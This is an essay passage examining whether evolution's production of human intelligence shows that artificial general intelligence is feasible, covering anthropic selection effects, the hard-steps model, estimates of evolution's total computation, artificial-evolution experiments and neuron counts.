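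Other things are hard for evolution to create but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples. He suggests treating evolution's success as an upper bound on a problem's difficulty. If we expect intelligent search to be much faster than blind search, the difficulty for us should be well below that bound. He adds that the speed-up may vary by problem. There has been hardly any so far for building mice, and the evolutionary argument alone gives no reason to think that building minds is more like building aeroplanes than building mice.

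### The selection effect

Intelligence evolved on Earth in about four billion years, but this doesn't show that evolution usually produces it in that time, so it doesn't establish the second premise. Shulman explains why by comparing intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it. We don't, so it probably isn't that hard. We can't make the same inference about intelligence, because nobody would exist to notice its absence on a planet where it never evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only worlds with observers are observed.

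Shulman and Bostrom contrast two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and there is no smooth path, so only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ develops it. The observable universe has about 10²⁴ stars, so intelligence would be likely to arise even once only if the whole universe were vastly larger. But wherever it did arise, the inhabitants would find a fossil record leading to themselves. They could make the same evolutionary argument, even though its second premise would be false.

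Whether our existence favors one scenario over the other depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You know all this, and then discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

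The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which here means everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely because the coin is fair. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a ten in a thousand chance, or 1%, if it landed tails. Your room number is therefore a hundred times as likely under heads, and the probability of heads rises to 100/101, about 99%.

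The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number, you should think tails a hundred times as likely. Seeing the number then multiplies the odds of heads by a hundred, so you end up thinking heads and tails equally likely.

Applying the self-sampling assumption to evolution confirms the suspicion about the second premise. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, then in both scenarios all of them find that evolution succeeded on their planet, so the observation does not favor either scenario. By contrast, finding animals with sonar on Earth is evidence of how common they are on planets with observers. If you were undecided between the hypotheses that 1% and 100% of such planets have animals with sonar, finding them on Earth would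 make the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first.

Under the self-indication assumption, our existence overwhelmingly favors Non-hard Intelligence, because Non-hard Intelligence would produce about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable, someone who accepted this assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence was false. But we also find ourselves on an old planet and see no aliens, and both observations would be unusual if intelligence arose quickly everywhere. Together with the assumption, they might suggest that evolving intelligence is of intermediate difficulty, taking several billion years and happening fairly reliably.

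This would save the evolutionary argument, but it has consequences that are hard to accept. The same reasoning makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as we gave that idea any chance beforehand. It also means that practically no fossil or experiment could change our view of how easily intelligence evolves, because the evidence would have to outweigh a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. An argument for AI that depends on this assumption will convince only people who accept these consequences, so everyone else needs evidence that the selection effect doesn't undermine.

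### Clever animals outside the human line

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence, and everything it required, evolved at least once among our own ancestors. Convergent evolution in other lineages, as in Moravec's example of octopuses, is therefore evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, even under the self-sampling assumption.

There is a fair amount of evidence that intelligence evolved independently in several lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they remember, signal visually and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook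 to lift a bucket of food from a vertical tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and deceive each other to protect their food stores. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number, and Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that ranks them with the great apes.

Anatomy suggests that birds' intelligence is partly inherited from the ancestor they shared with mammals 300 million years ago and partly independent. Mammals do much of their higher processing in the neocortex, a sheet of tissue with six layers. Birds have no such sheet and do much of the corresponding work in dense clusters of neurons. But both kinds of forebrain are made of the same basic types of cell, some of which excite their neighbours while others inhibit them. Birds and mammals seem to have inherited many of these parts from their common ancestor and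 separately evolved ways of arranging them into a clever brain.

So if any step toward crow-level intelligence needed astronomical luck, it probably came before the lineages separated. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, inherited from a common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some obscure feature of the early nervous system might likewise have been both essential to later intelligence and extraordinarily lucky. The evolution of neurons might have required such luck, since by their account nervous systems evolved only once.

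The more serious doubt is whether a crow's or an octopus's brain could be extended to human level. Chess programs beat every human at chess, but nobody could turn one into a scientist by improving it. If animal brains are similarly limited, the fact that they evolved easily is weak evidence about AGI. Shulman lists three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from flatworm-like beginnings, there may be a very improbable step between clever animals and us, or our common ancestor with these animals may have had an unusually extensible brain, and we observe this only because we would not exist otherwise.

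No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, and scientists disagree about how much this matters. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) recounts an exchange between the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Mayr argued that only one of some 50 billion species had evolved such intelligence, which suggested to him that the probability was low. Sagan replied that many individually unlikely paths can add up to a likely outcome. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also consider that language might have required a specific combination of genetic variants, none useful alone. Selection could not have built up such a combination gradually, so the wait for it could have been very long.

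However, the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent a second from doing so. Humans have driven many large animals to extinction and taken over as the dominant tool-users. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) adds that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, possibly including the Neanderthals, before our species displaced the others. It also cites a comparative review that found no higher cognitive ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other animals. These points make Mayr's count weaker evidence. But an explanation of why we have no equals is not evidence that equals would otherwise have evolved, and Neanderthals were too closely related to us to count as much of an independent trial.

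### What the timing shows

The dates in the fossil record are the other evidence that the selection effect doesn't undermine. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life had taken roughly as long to appear as the Sun would keep the Earth habitable. On current estimates, the Earth's habitable period is about 5.5 billion years, and we appeared with about a billion years left. A star's lifetime and the speed of evolution depend on unrelated processes, so there was no obvious reason for the two lengths of time to be so similar.

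Carter considered how long intelligence would typically take to evolve on a planet like ours. If it took much less time than the planet has, we would probably find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it took much more, most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would tend to produce it late, as ours did. A typical time close to the star's lifetime would be a coincidence. Carter concluded that the typical time is much longer than the star's lifetime, and explained this by one or more hard steps, evolutionary transitions so improbable that the expected wait for each exceeds the planet's habitable life. According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), researchers had introduced the same mathematical model in 1953 to describe the appearance of cancer, where it is now standard.

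Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, worked out how such steps should be spaced. Shulman and Bostrom quote his illustration, in which someone has an hour to open five combination locks, one after another, by trying numbers at random. The locks have from one to five dials and take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone runs out of time, and we hear only about the successes. In one successful run, the locks take about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks are recognisable by their short times, but the other three take about equally long. Even a lock with an average time of a million years would take 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful run. A very hard lock is almost equally likely to open at any moment of the hour, so if it does open in time, we can't infer how hard it was from when it opened.

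The time left after the last hard step is similar to the time between hard steps, so we can use the dates to estimate how many there were. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Intelligence appeared on Earth about four fifths of the way through the habitable period. Among planets where intelligence appears before the habitable period ends, the share where it appears that early is 0.8ⁿ, which is 80% for one hard step, 41% for four, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty. The dates are therefore consistent with a handful of hard steps but not with dozens. Watson (2008) gave four as the best guess. Carter first estimated one or two, when people expected the Earth to stay habitable for much longer, but later argued for a higher number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

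The implications for AI depend on when the hard steps occurred. Suppose there were five, and the last was the appearance of human intelligence. Under the model, each of the other four is equally likely to fall at any time in the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them falls within the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees is about half a percent. For the roughly 70 million years since the first primates, it is about 6%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that there was at most one hard step after the chimpanzee split, and Shulman extends this to the whole history of primates. If there was no hard step after the split, he adds, a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities might appear only shortly before one with ours.

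Hard steps early in evolution would matter much less to engineers. The origin of life or of complex cells may have taken great luck, but programmers already have working computers and don't need to repeat either step. So even if most planets with life never produce intelligence, the work left for engineers could still be easy.

But the model assumes that a failed step can be retried indefinitely. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* also allows for steps that a planet can try only once, which add nothing to n and so don't affect the timing. The first nervous system may have been such a step. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that some early designs could lead to human-level intelligence and others could not, and that whichever came first took over the available niches. If nearly all planets got a dead-end design, intelligence would be very rare, yet the planets where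 it did evolve would show the same dates as Earth. This is close to Shulman's third possibility, the lucky extensible ancestor, and neither the clever animals nor the dates can rule it out.

### Was evolution lucky, or was it waiting for oxygen?

Researchers also dispute whether there were any hard steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried not to assume that there were. They used the dates of up to four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) to estimate how long each would normally take. They started by treating every order of magnitude as equally likely, from the time a bacterium needs to divide up to 10¹⁹ years. They then corrected for the fact that we could only observe a history in which every transition happened in time.

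Before the model used the dates of the transitions, these assumptions gave an 18% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1% chance of completing all four. Afterwards, the probability was 0.03%, and the model gave an 89% probability that the chance is below one in 10²⁴, or less than one success for all the stars in the observable universe. The probability fell because the dates are evidence against fast transitions but not against very slow ones. A transition that took a billion years probably doesn't normally take a hundred million, but it could normally take a trillion years or a trillion trillion, because observers would see much the same dates in either case.

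The result therefore depends heavily on how slow we allow the transitions to be. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that their limit of 10¹⁹ years is arbitrary. With a limit of about four billion years for each transition, the model would give even odds that a planet like Earth has a better than 10% chance. They consider that limit unreasonably low, which seems right given how little anyone knows about the origin of life. But their calculation is stronger evidence that the fossil record is compatible with extreme luck than that such luck occurred. They also acknowledge that their conclusion would reverse under the self-indication assumption.

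Mills and colleagues, who are mostly geobiologists and astronomers, propose that there were no hard steps. The main evidence that a transition was improbable is that it seems to have happened only once, but they suggest other reasons it might look that way. One is that evidence of other occurrences may have been lost. More than a billion years ago, complex cells absorbed the photosynthetic bacteria that became chloroplasts, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* had independently done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of its kind are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have found out.

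Another reason is that the first lineage to make a transition can prevent others from making it, by filling the niche or changing the environment. Life probably could not begin again today, because photosynthesis has added oxygen to the air, and the chemistry that led to the first cells needed air without it.

Mills and colleagues also explain our late arrival differently, by arguing that the Earth became suitable for humans late. Carter had written that it was hard to think of a reason why intelligence should have been greatly delayed if it was easy to evolve, but the history of atmospheric oxygen suggests one. People need at least 53% to 59% of the present level of oxygen to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, so humans could not have lived here for the first 91% of the Earth's history.

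Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already run a version of their model in which the last transitions could not begin until there was enough oxygen. This made faster rates more plausible, but the model still gave more than 60% probability to rates at which intelligence arises on fewer than one planet in a trillion. They argue that chance is the simpler explanation, since a rival account has to explain the delays before both complex cells and humans. Mills and colleagues offer a separate environmental explanation for each transition, but some of these are speculative. They also concede that their account needs the rise of oxygen to have been likely, since otherwise there would still be hard steps, though geological ones. They say they have not refuted Carter's model. As a test, they propose checking whether the atmospheres of distant Earth-like planets commonly show the same stages as ours.

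I think Mills and colleagues have shown that we don't have to accept Carter's inference. If they are right, the second premise is much stronger, and the slowness of evolution doesn't suggest that intelligence is hard to design, because engineers don't have to wait for oxygen levels to rise.

### What an engineer can conclude

Uncertainty about how lucky evolution was doesn't matter much to the claim that artificial general intelligence is possible. The human brain shows that a physical system can be generally intelligent, even if evolution produces such a system on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The argument still needs the premise that a computer can reproduce what the brain does, which evolution's success does not establish. Bad odds also wouldn't prevent engineers from copying the result, since simulating a brain doesn't require repeating the search that found it.

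The claim that engineers will find their own design soon is weaker, because it does depend on how lucky evolution was. The clever animals and the dates make it unlikely that evolution needed a long series of lucky accidents between the first nervous systems and humans, but they don't rule out one hard step near the end or one lucky accident at the beginning. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under the self-sampling assumption the evidence gives perhaps moderate support to the second premise. That seems about right, and it is more support than a sceptic might expect from a single planet.

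All of this gives very little support to the sufficiency claim. Even if evolution found intelligence easily, it could change everything about an animal, including the wiring of its brain, the rules by which it learned, its senses and its body. Testing the claim would require holding one architecture fixed and adding compute, which evolution never did. We don't know whether the first nervous systems would ever have produced an animal as intelligent as a crow if they had only grown larger, with no change in design. A supporter of the claim can say that the transformer already includes whatever evolution had to discover, but the evidence for that has to come from transformers.

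Chalmers accepted the evolutionary argument but still wrote in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck in AI was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He gave better than even odds of human-level AI before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. AI has changed a lot since then, but his view that software was the bottleneck was consistent with accepting the evolutionary argument.

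## How much computation did evolution use, and could it be repeated?

Even if luck played no major part in human evolution, the argument from evolutionary algorithms works only if engineers can feasibly run as much selection on a computer. Whether they can depends on how much computation evolution used. Most estimates add up the activity of every nervous system that has ever existed, and the best known is the 10⁴¹ FLOP mentioned earlier.

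### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom leave out bacteria, since engineers don't need to repeat the evolution of cells. They count only neurons, most of which belong to insects. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. Many have only a few thousand neurons, but Shulman and Bostrom deliberately overestimate by giving every insect as many as a fruit fly, 10⁵, for a total of 10²⁴. They then multiply by ten to cover birds, mammals, small crustaceans and all other animals. Humans hardly affect the result, since before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with under 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

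The next step is to estimate how much computation it takes to simulate one neuron, which depends on how much detail matters. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane, takes 1.2 million, and models that divide the cell into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as Hodgkin-Huxley. A model that treats groups of neurons as units may need 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one, or 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

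Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, which means running a billion times faster than real time. For 10²⁵ neurons at 1 FLOP/s each, that takes 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, it takes 10⁴⁴. Their published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper figure matches this calculation, but the lower one looks like a mistake, because it implies only 0.001 FLOP/s per neuron.

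The slip affects their conclusion that even a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that pace brings fifteen tenfold gains, which would raise the top speed to 10³¹ FLOP/s. The conclusion is therefore doubtful on the printed figure but correct on the recalculated one.

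These figures are rates. Multiplying them by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10⁷, gives totals from 3 × 10⁴¹ to more than 10⁵¹ FLOP. The totals don't depend on the one-year deadline, since a slower machine would take longer to do the same work.

### The 10⁴¹ estimate

The usually quoted figure for evolution's computation comes from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition depends on a system's effects rather than on whether it matches human abilities. Evolution's total computation was one of six biological reference points for the forecast.

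She dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, when animals split from other complex life. That is 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounds to 10¹⁶. She guesses that our average ancestor over that time was tiny and computed about as much as a nematode worm. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive today, and she takes 10²¹ as the typical population. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, and she allows each worm 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together the worms perform 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds. Today's seven billion or so humans, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, would add nearly as much per second as the worms, but the human population has been this large only very recently.

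This is close to the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range once the slip is corrected, but the agreement is partly accidental. The worm has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure implies about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons would have performed about 3 × 10⁴² FLOP in the same time, thirty times her total. Cotra considered her estimate uncertain by several orders of magnitude and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any of the others.

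Cotra's report gives 10⁴¹, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review of her forecast, gives 10⁴⁵. The review may have confused her figure with a later estimate of 10⁴⁵ by Ege Erdil, who used a different method.

No training run has come close to either number. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, put xAI's Grok 4 training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest published estimate when the model came out in July 2025. The 10⁴¹ FLOP figure for evolution is 200 trillion times as much. The energy required would be enough to rule out repeating that computation. A good AI chip performs very roughly 10¹² FLOP per joule, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 10²⁹ joules, about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in 25,000 years.

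Cotra nevertheless thought it about 90% likely that this much compute, or less, would be enough to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. This estimate is close to the sufficiency claim, but 10⁴¹ FLOP is so much compute that someone could accept the estimate and still expect that nobody will ever build AGI without better ideas.

### Simulating the world as well

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that Cotra's estimate counts neurons but leaves out the environment that brains evolved in response to. In a 2023 project, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to quantify this and several other criticisms.

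Sempere had suggested two possible yardsticks, the video game Minecraft, which needs a computer capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere, which needs about 4 × 10¹³. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running these for a billion years would take 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, both negligible next to Cotra's total of 10⁴¹. But each figure covers only one copy of the world, and computers this small could not keep track of 10²¹ worms. Giving every worm its own copy of Minecraft would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. A compromise would be to use as much computation for the world as for the brains in it. This would only double Cotra's total, and would be enough to run a separate Minecraft computer for every five-metre square of the Earth's surface.

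A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose went much further and proposed simulating the molecules. He started with 10¹⁰ people made of 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplied by a million to include other organisms and their surroundings, and assumed one FLOP per atom per second. This comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that one FLOP per atom is almost certainly too little and that the factor of a million is arbitrary.

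Shulman and Bostrom had already considered the objection that the simulated world must be realistic. They thought the best environment for evolving intelligence was unlikely to be the one that copies nature as closely as possible, since a designed environment could reward abstract reasoning directly instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. Many AI programs already learn in environments that take very little computation to run, such as board games and theorem provers. Robots could use the real world without any need to simulate it, but only at its own speed, so repeating the important steps might take millions of years.

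Sempere is right that 10⁴¹ FLOP is not a safe upper limit. How far to raise it depends on how detailed a simulated world must be for intelligence to evolve, which nobody knows. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for the simplest world that might be enough before giving up. They also noticed that once the simulated Earth is simpler than the real one, the result is a guess about how much computation would suffice rather than a measure of how much evolution used.

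Jennifer Lin, another critic, raised a problem that more FLOP might not solve. A rerun of evolution has to search among brain designs, and evolution seems to have explored a far wider range of them than the AI methods of 2020 covered. Signals in brains run in both directions, the wiring changes during life, and the cells change state by more complicated rules than the units of artificial networks do. A rerun that could only vary the size of a standard network might never find a brain. Lin didn't quantify this. If she is right, the compute estimate depends on first choosing an architecture.

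Any luck that evolution needed would also add to the bill. Erdil put this correction at somewhere between nothing and six orders of magnitude.

### What the energy supply allows

Erdil's figure of 10⁴⁵ comes from treating the Earth as a computer with a limited supply of energy. The planet absorbs about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules when the temperature is 3 degrees above absolute zero. A year's sunlight could therefore power about 10⁴⁷ erasures.

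He then makes rough deductions. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures. Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy. Most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution, which removes another factor of 100 to 1,000. The Earth's surface is about 300 degrees above absolute zero, which removes a final factor of 100. These deductions leave between 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP a year. Erdil settles on 10³⁶ a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

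Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of the human body, reasoning that the average joule of sunlight does less computing than the average joule of food a person eats. They report an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, somewhat below Cotra's estimate. Using the efficiency of the brain alone raises the limit to 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

The inputs they describe don't seem to give the printed limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. A person uses about 100 watts, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s yields 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that rate, the 4 × 10³³ joules in a billion years of sunlight would allow 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP, about two million times the printed figure. Unless their spreadsheet contains some further deduction, that figure is not a real upper limit.

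A more useful limit starts from the energy that plants and algae capture, which is roughly 10¹⁴ watts and supports nearly all animal life. If all of it had gone into bodies that computed as efficiently as ours for a billion years, they would have performed about 3 × 10⁴³ FLOP. Cotra's figure is well below this limit, so the limit gives no reason to lower it. But it suggests that the upper part of Shulman and Bostrom's range reflects how wasteful a very detailed simulation would be rather than how much useful computing animals did.

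### Searching with a purpose

The largest correction probably lowers the estimate, because an engineer could select for intelligence deliberately, which natural selection did not do. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste in evolution. Intelligence uses energy and slows growth, so selection often works against it. In a very dangerous environment, animals die before learning pays off. Much selection goes into contests between immune systems and parasites, which have nothing to do with thinking. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have killed their carriers every time. Cotra adds that the number of worms depends on their food supply, and a designer would choose a far smaller population. A designer could also test directly for the wanted ability, whereas in nature a clever animal may starve in a drought while a stupid one survives.

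Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, avoiding this waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. These savings would reduce Cotra's total to 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ FLOP. 10³⁶ FLOP is out of reach, 10³¹ is about 20,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4, and a laptop could do 10¹⁶ in a few hours. The last figure can't be right, because if so little computation were enough, someone would already have evolved a mind by accident. So the largest saving is believable only if the true starting figure is near the top of the range.

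The estimate is a rough guide to how much computation an extremely wasteful search would need, assuming that supplying the world and the range of designs takes none. It therefore doesn't show whether artificial selection for intelligence is practical. Experiments would be needed to find out how much less computation a better search would use.

### What artificial evolution has produced

People have run evolution on computers for almost as long as computers have existed. In the early 1950s, Nils Barricelli filled a computer's memory with numbers that copied themselves and moved according to simple rules. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts his work with that of John von Neumann and Christopher Langton, who designed individual self-copying machines. Barricelli designed only the rules, and complicated self-copying patterns emerged from them.

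Thomas Ray's Tierra, the best-known later system, started with more built in. As *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts, Ray wrote a self-copying program by hand and released copies of it to compete for memory and processor time. Mutations produced partnerships between programs, as well as parasites that used other programs' copying code. Avida, a similar system, also started from a handwritten ancestor and gave extra running time to programs that performed useful calculations. In both systems, the programmers supplied self-copying, which evolution depends on, so it didn't have to arise on its own.

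In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tried to start before that step. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte strings and treated each string as a program in a ten-instruction language that let programs read and overwrite their own text. The computer repeatedly joined two strings end to end, ran the result for at most 8,192 steps, cut it in half and put the halves back. Nothing rewarded any behaviour. In 40% of 1,000 runs, a program that copied itself over its partner took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

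They argued that the replicators came mostly from programs modifying themselves and each other, not from lucky random strings. A follow-up by some of the same researchers (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) weakens that claim. The researchers built a detector that recognises a replicator in *BFF* as soon as it appears. The first one appeared after an average of 5 million tested programs in the soup, compared with 29 million when drawing completely random strings. But most random bytes aren't instructions, and when the researchers drew instructions half the time, the average fell to 450,000. It fell to 94,000 when they also favoured the number 64, which helps a program find the start of the neighbouring string.

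Two small hints from people who understood the problem therefore made random search about 300 times faster, which made it about 50 times faster than the interacting soup. Interaction was still necessary for a replicator to spread, but it was not an especially good way of finding one. The choice of language also mattered. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues got replicators in several other languages, including the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They got none in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. Replicators can exist in SUBLEQ, but the shortest handmade ones are much longer than those in the other languages.

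The first replicator in the soup appeared after at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ program steps, which one processor can run in minutes. So it is hardly evidence against evolution that such experiments have not gone beyond self-copying programs and their parasites. Supporters of the compute view can fairly say that nobody has tried with nearly enough computation. But the experiments also give no indication of how a soup would get from copying to reasoning, and even the copying depended heavily on how people had designed the programming language.

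Recent successes of artificial evolution started much further along. In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab used an evolution strategy to tune already trained language models with up to eight billion weights, the adjustable numbers in a network. They made about 30 copies of a model, added a little random noise to each copy's weights, and scored the copies on a task such as combining given numbers to reach a target. They then adjusted the original model's weights in the direction of the noise added to the copies that scored well, and repeated the process. On the number puzzle, this method did better than the standard reinforcement learning methods, which also learn from scores. Many researchers had assumed that so few copies would not be enough to tune billions of weights.

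Those models had already learned from trillions of words by gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks. They could read the puzzle and do most of the arithmetic before selection began. The result therefore provides good evidence that selection can improve a capable network, but very little evidence about whether selection could have produced one.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, evolves computer programs. People supply a starting program and an automatic test that scores each new version. A language model reads some of the best versions so far and proposes changes, the test scores the results, and the system keeps the good ones for further rounds. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. The results were worse when DeepMind removed the evolutionary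 loop or used only a weaker language model.

The loop therefore contributed to the results, but AlphaEvolve's mutations are very different from nature's. A random change to a program usually breaks it, while the language model proposes changes that a programmer might try, using what it learned from a large amount of human code. That knowledge probably reduces the computation needed by many orders of magnitude compared with random mutation, and it means that AlphaEvolve is not evidence that evolution without such knowledge would get as far.

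### Why gradient descent learns more from each trial

Selection yields very little information per trial. If we test 30 variants and keep the best, we gain about five bits, enough to pick out one of 30 possibilities. We learn that the winner did better, but not which of its changes helped and which, if any, did harm.

In gradient descent, the network makes a prediction, and the computer compares it with the right answer. It then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the prediction. For GPT-3, the computer can therefore find the contributions of all 175 billion weights with about as much computation as three predictions. Finding them by changing one weight at a time and measuring the change in error would take 175 billion extra predictions.

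Trying random changes to all the weights at once takes less computation but gives a very poor estimate of the gradient. In a network with seven billion weights, 30 random directions capture on average only about four billionths of the gradient's squared length. Qiu's method presumably worked because earlier training had left the models in a state where a great many small changes improved the score, so a poor estimate was good enough. The reinforcement learning methods it was compared with also had little information to work with, since a model may write a long answer and receive one score for all of it, whereas in ordinary language training it gets a correction at every word.

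Sex makes natural selection more efficient than this comparison suggests, because it combines good mutations from different parents. The physicist David MacKay calculated that in a simple model a species without sex gains about one bit of information per generation, while a sexual species can gain up to roughly the square root of its genome's size in bits. The human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, so the limit would be under 80,000 bits per generation. But a human generation takes more than twenty years, while a training run can make many thousands of updates to billions of weights in a few months.

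The difference helps explain how AI has come this far with so little compute. AlphaStar learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II at the level of top human players using about 10²³ FLOP. By Cotra's estimates, the animals of the past together did that much computation every hundredth of a second. She notes that if training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish.

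The comparison is biased in favor of gradient descent, though, because AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, and language models learn from text that people wrote. Both relied on the products of human brains, which evolution had already used compute to develop. No one knows how much compute gradient descent would need to reach human intelligence without any human data, and the success of language models isn't enough to determine it.

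Gradient descent also needs an error that changes smoothly with the weights, and it works within a structure that someone has already chosen. It can strengthen or weaken a connection, but ordinary training can't turn a network into a different kind of network. To find better kinds, researchers still try out designs, compare the results and keep the better ones. This is much closer to natural selection, though it involves far fewer trials than evolution had and more thought behind each one.

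## Do brains owe their intelligence to size or to specialised design?

Evolution could make animals more intelligent by giving them more neurons or by changing how the neurons connect and learn. If intelligent species differ from others mainly in the number of neurons, brains are good evidence that adding compute to a general architecture makes it more intelligent. If they differ mainly in design, engineers may have to find the right design before more compute helps much.

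### The human brain as a large primate brain

The case for size rests largely on the work of Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University who has counted the neurons of many species. Neurons are much denser in some parts of a brain than in others, so counts from a few thin slices can be misleading. Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent avoided this problem by turning brains into a uniform liquid. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Researchers cut a brain into blocks and grind each block in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They mix the liquid, count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope, and scale the count up to the full volume. An antibody that attaches to neurons' nuclei shows what share of the cells are neurons.

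The average human brain has an estimated 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that is central to perception, language and reasoning. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement.

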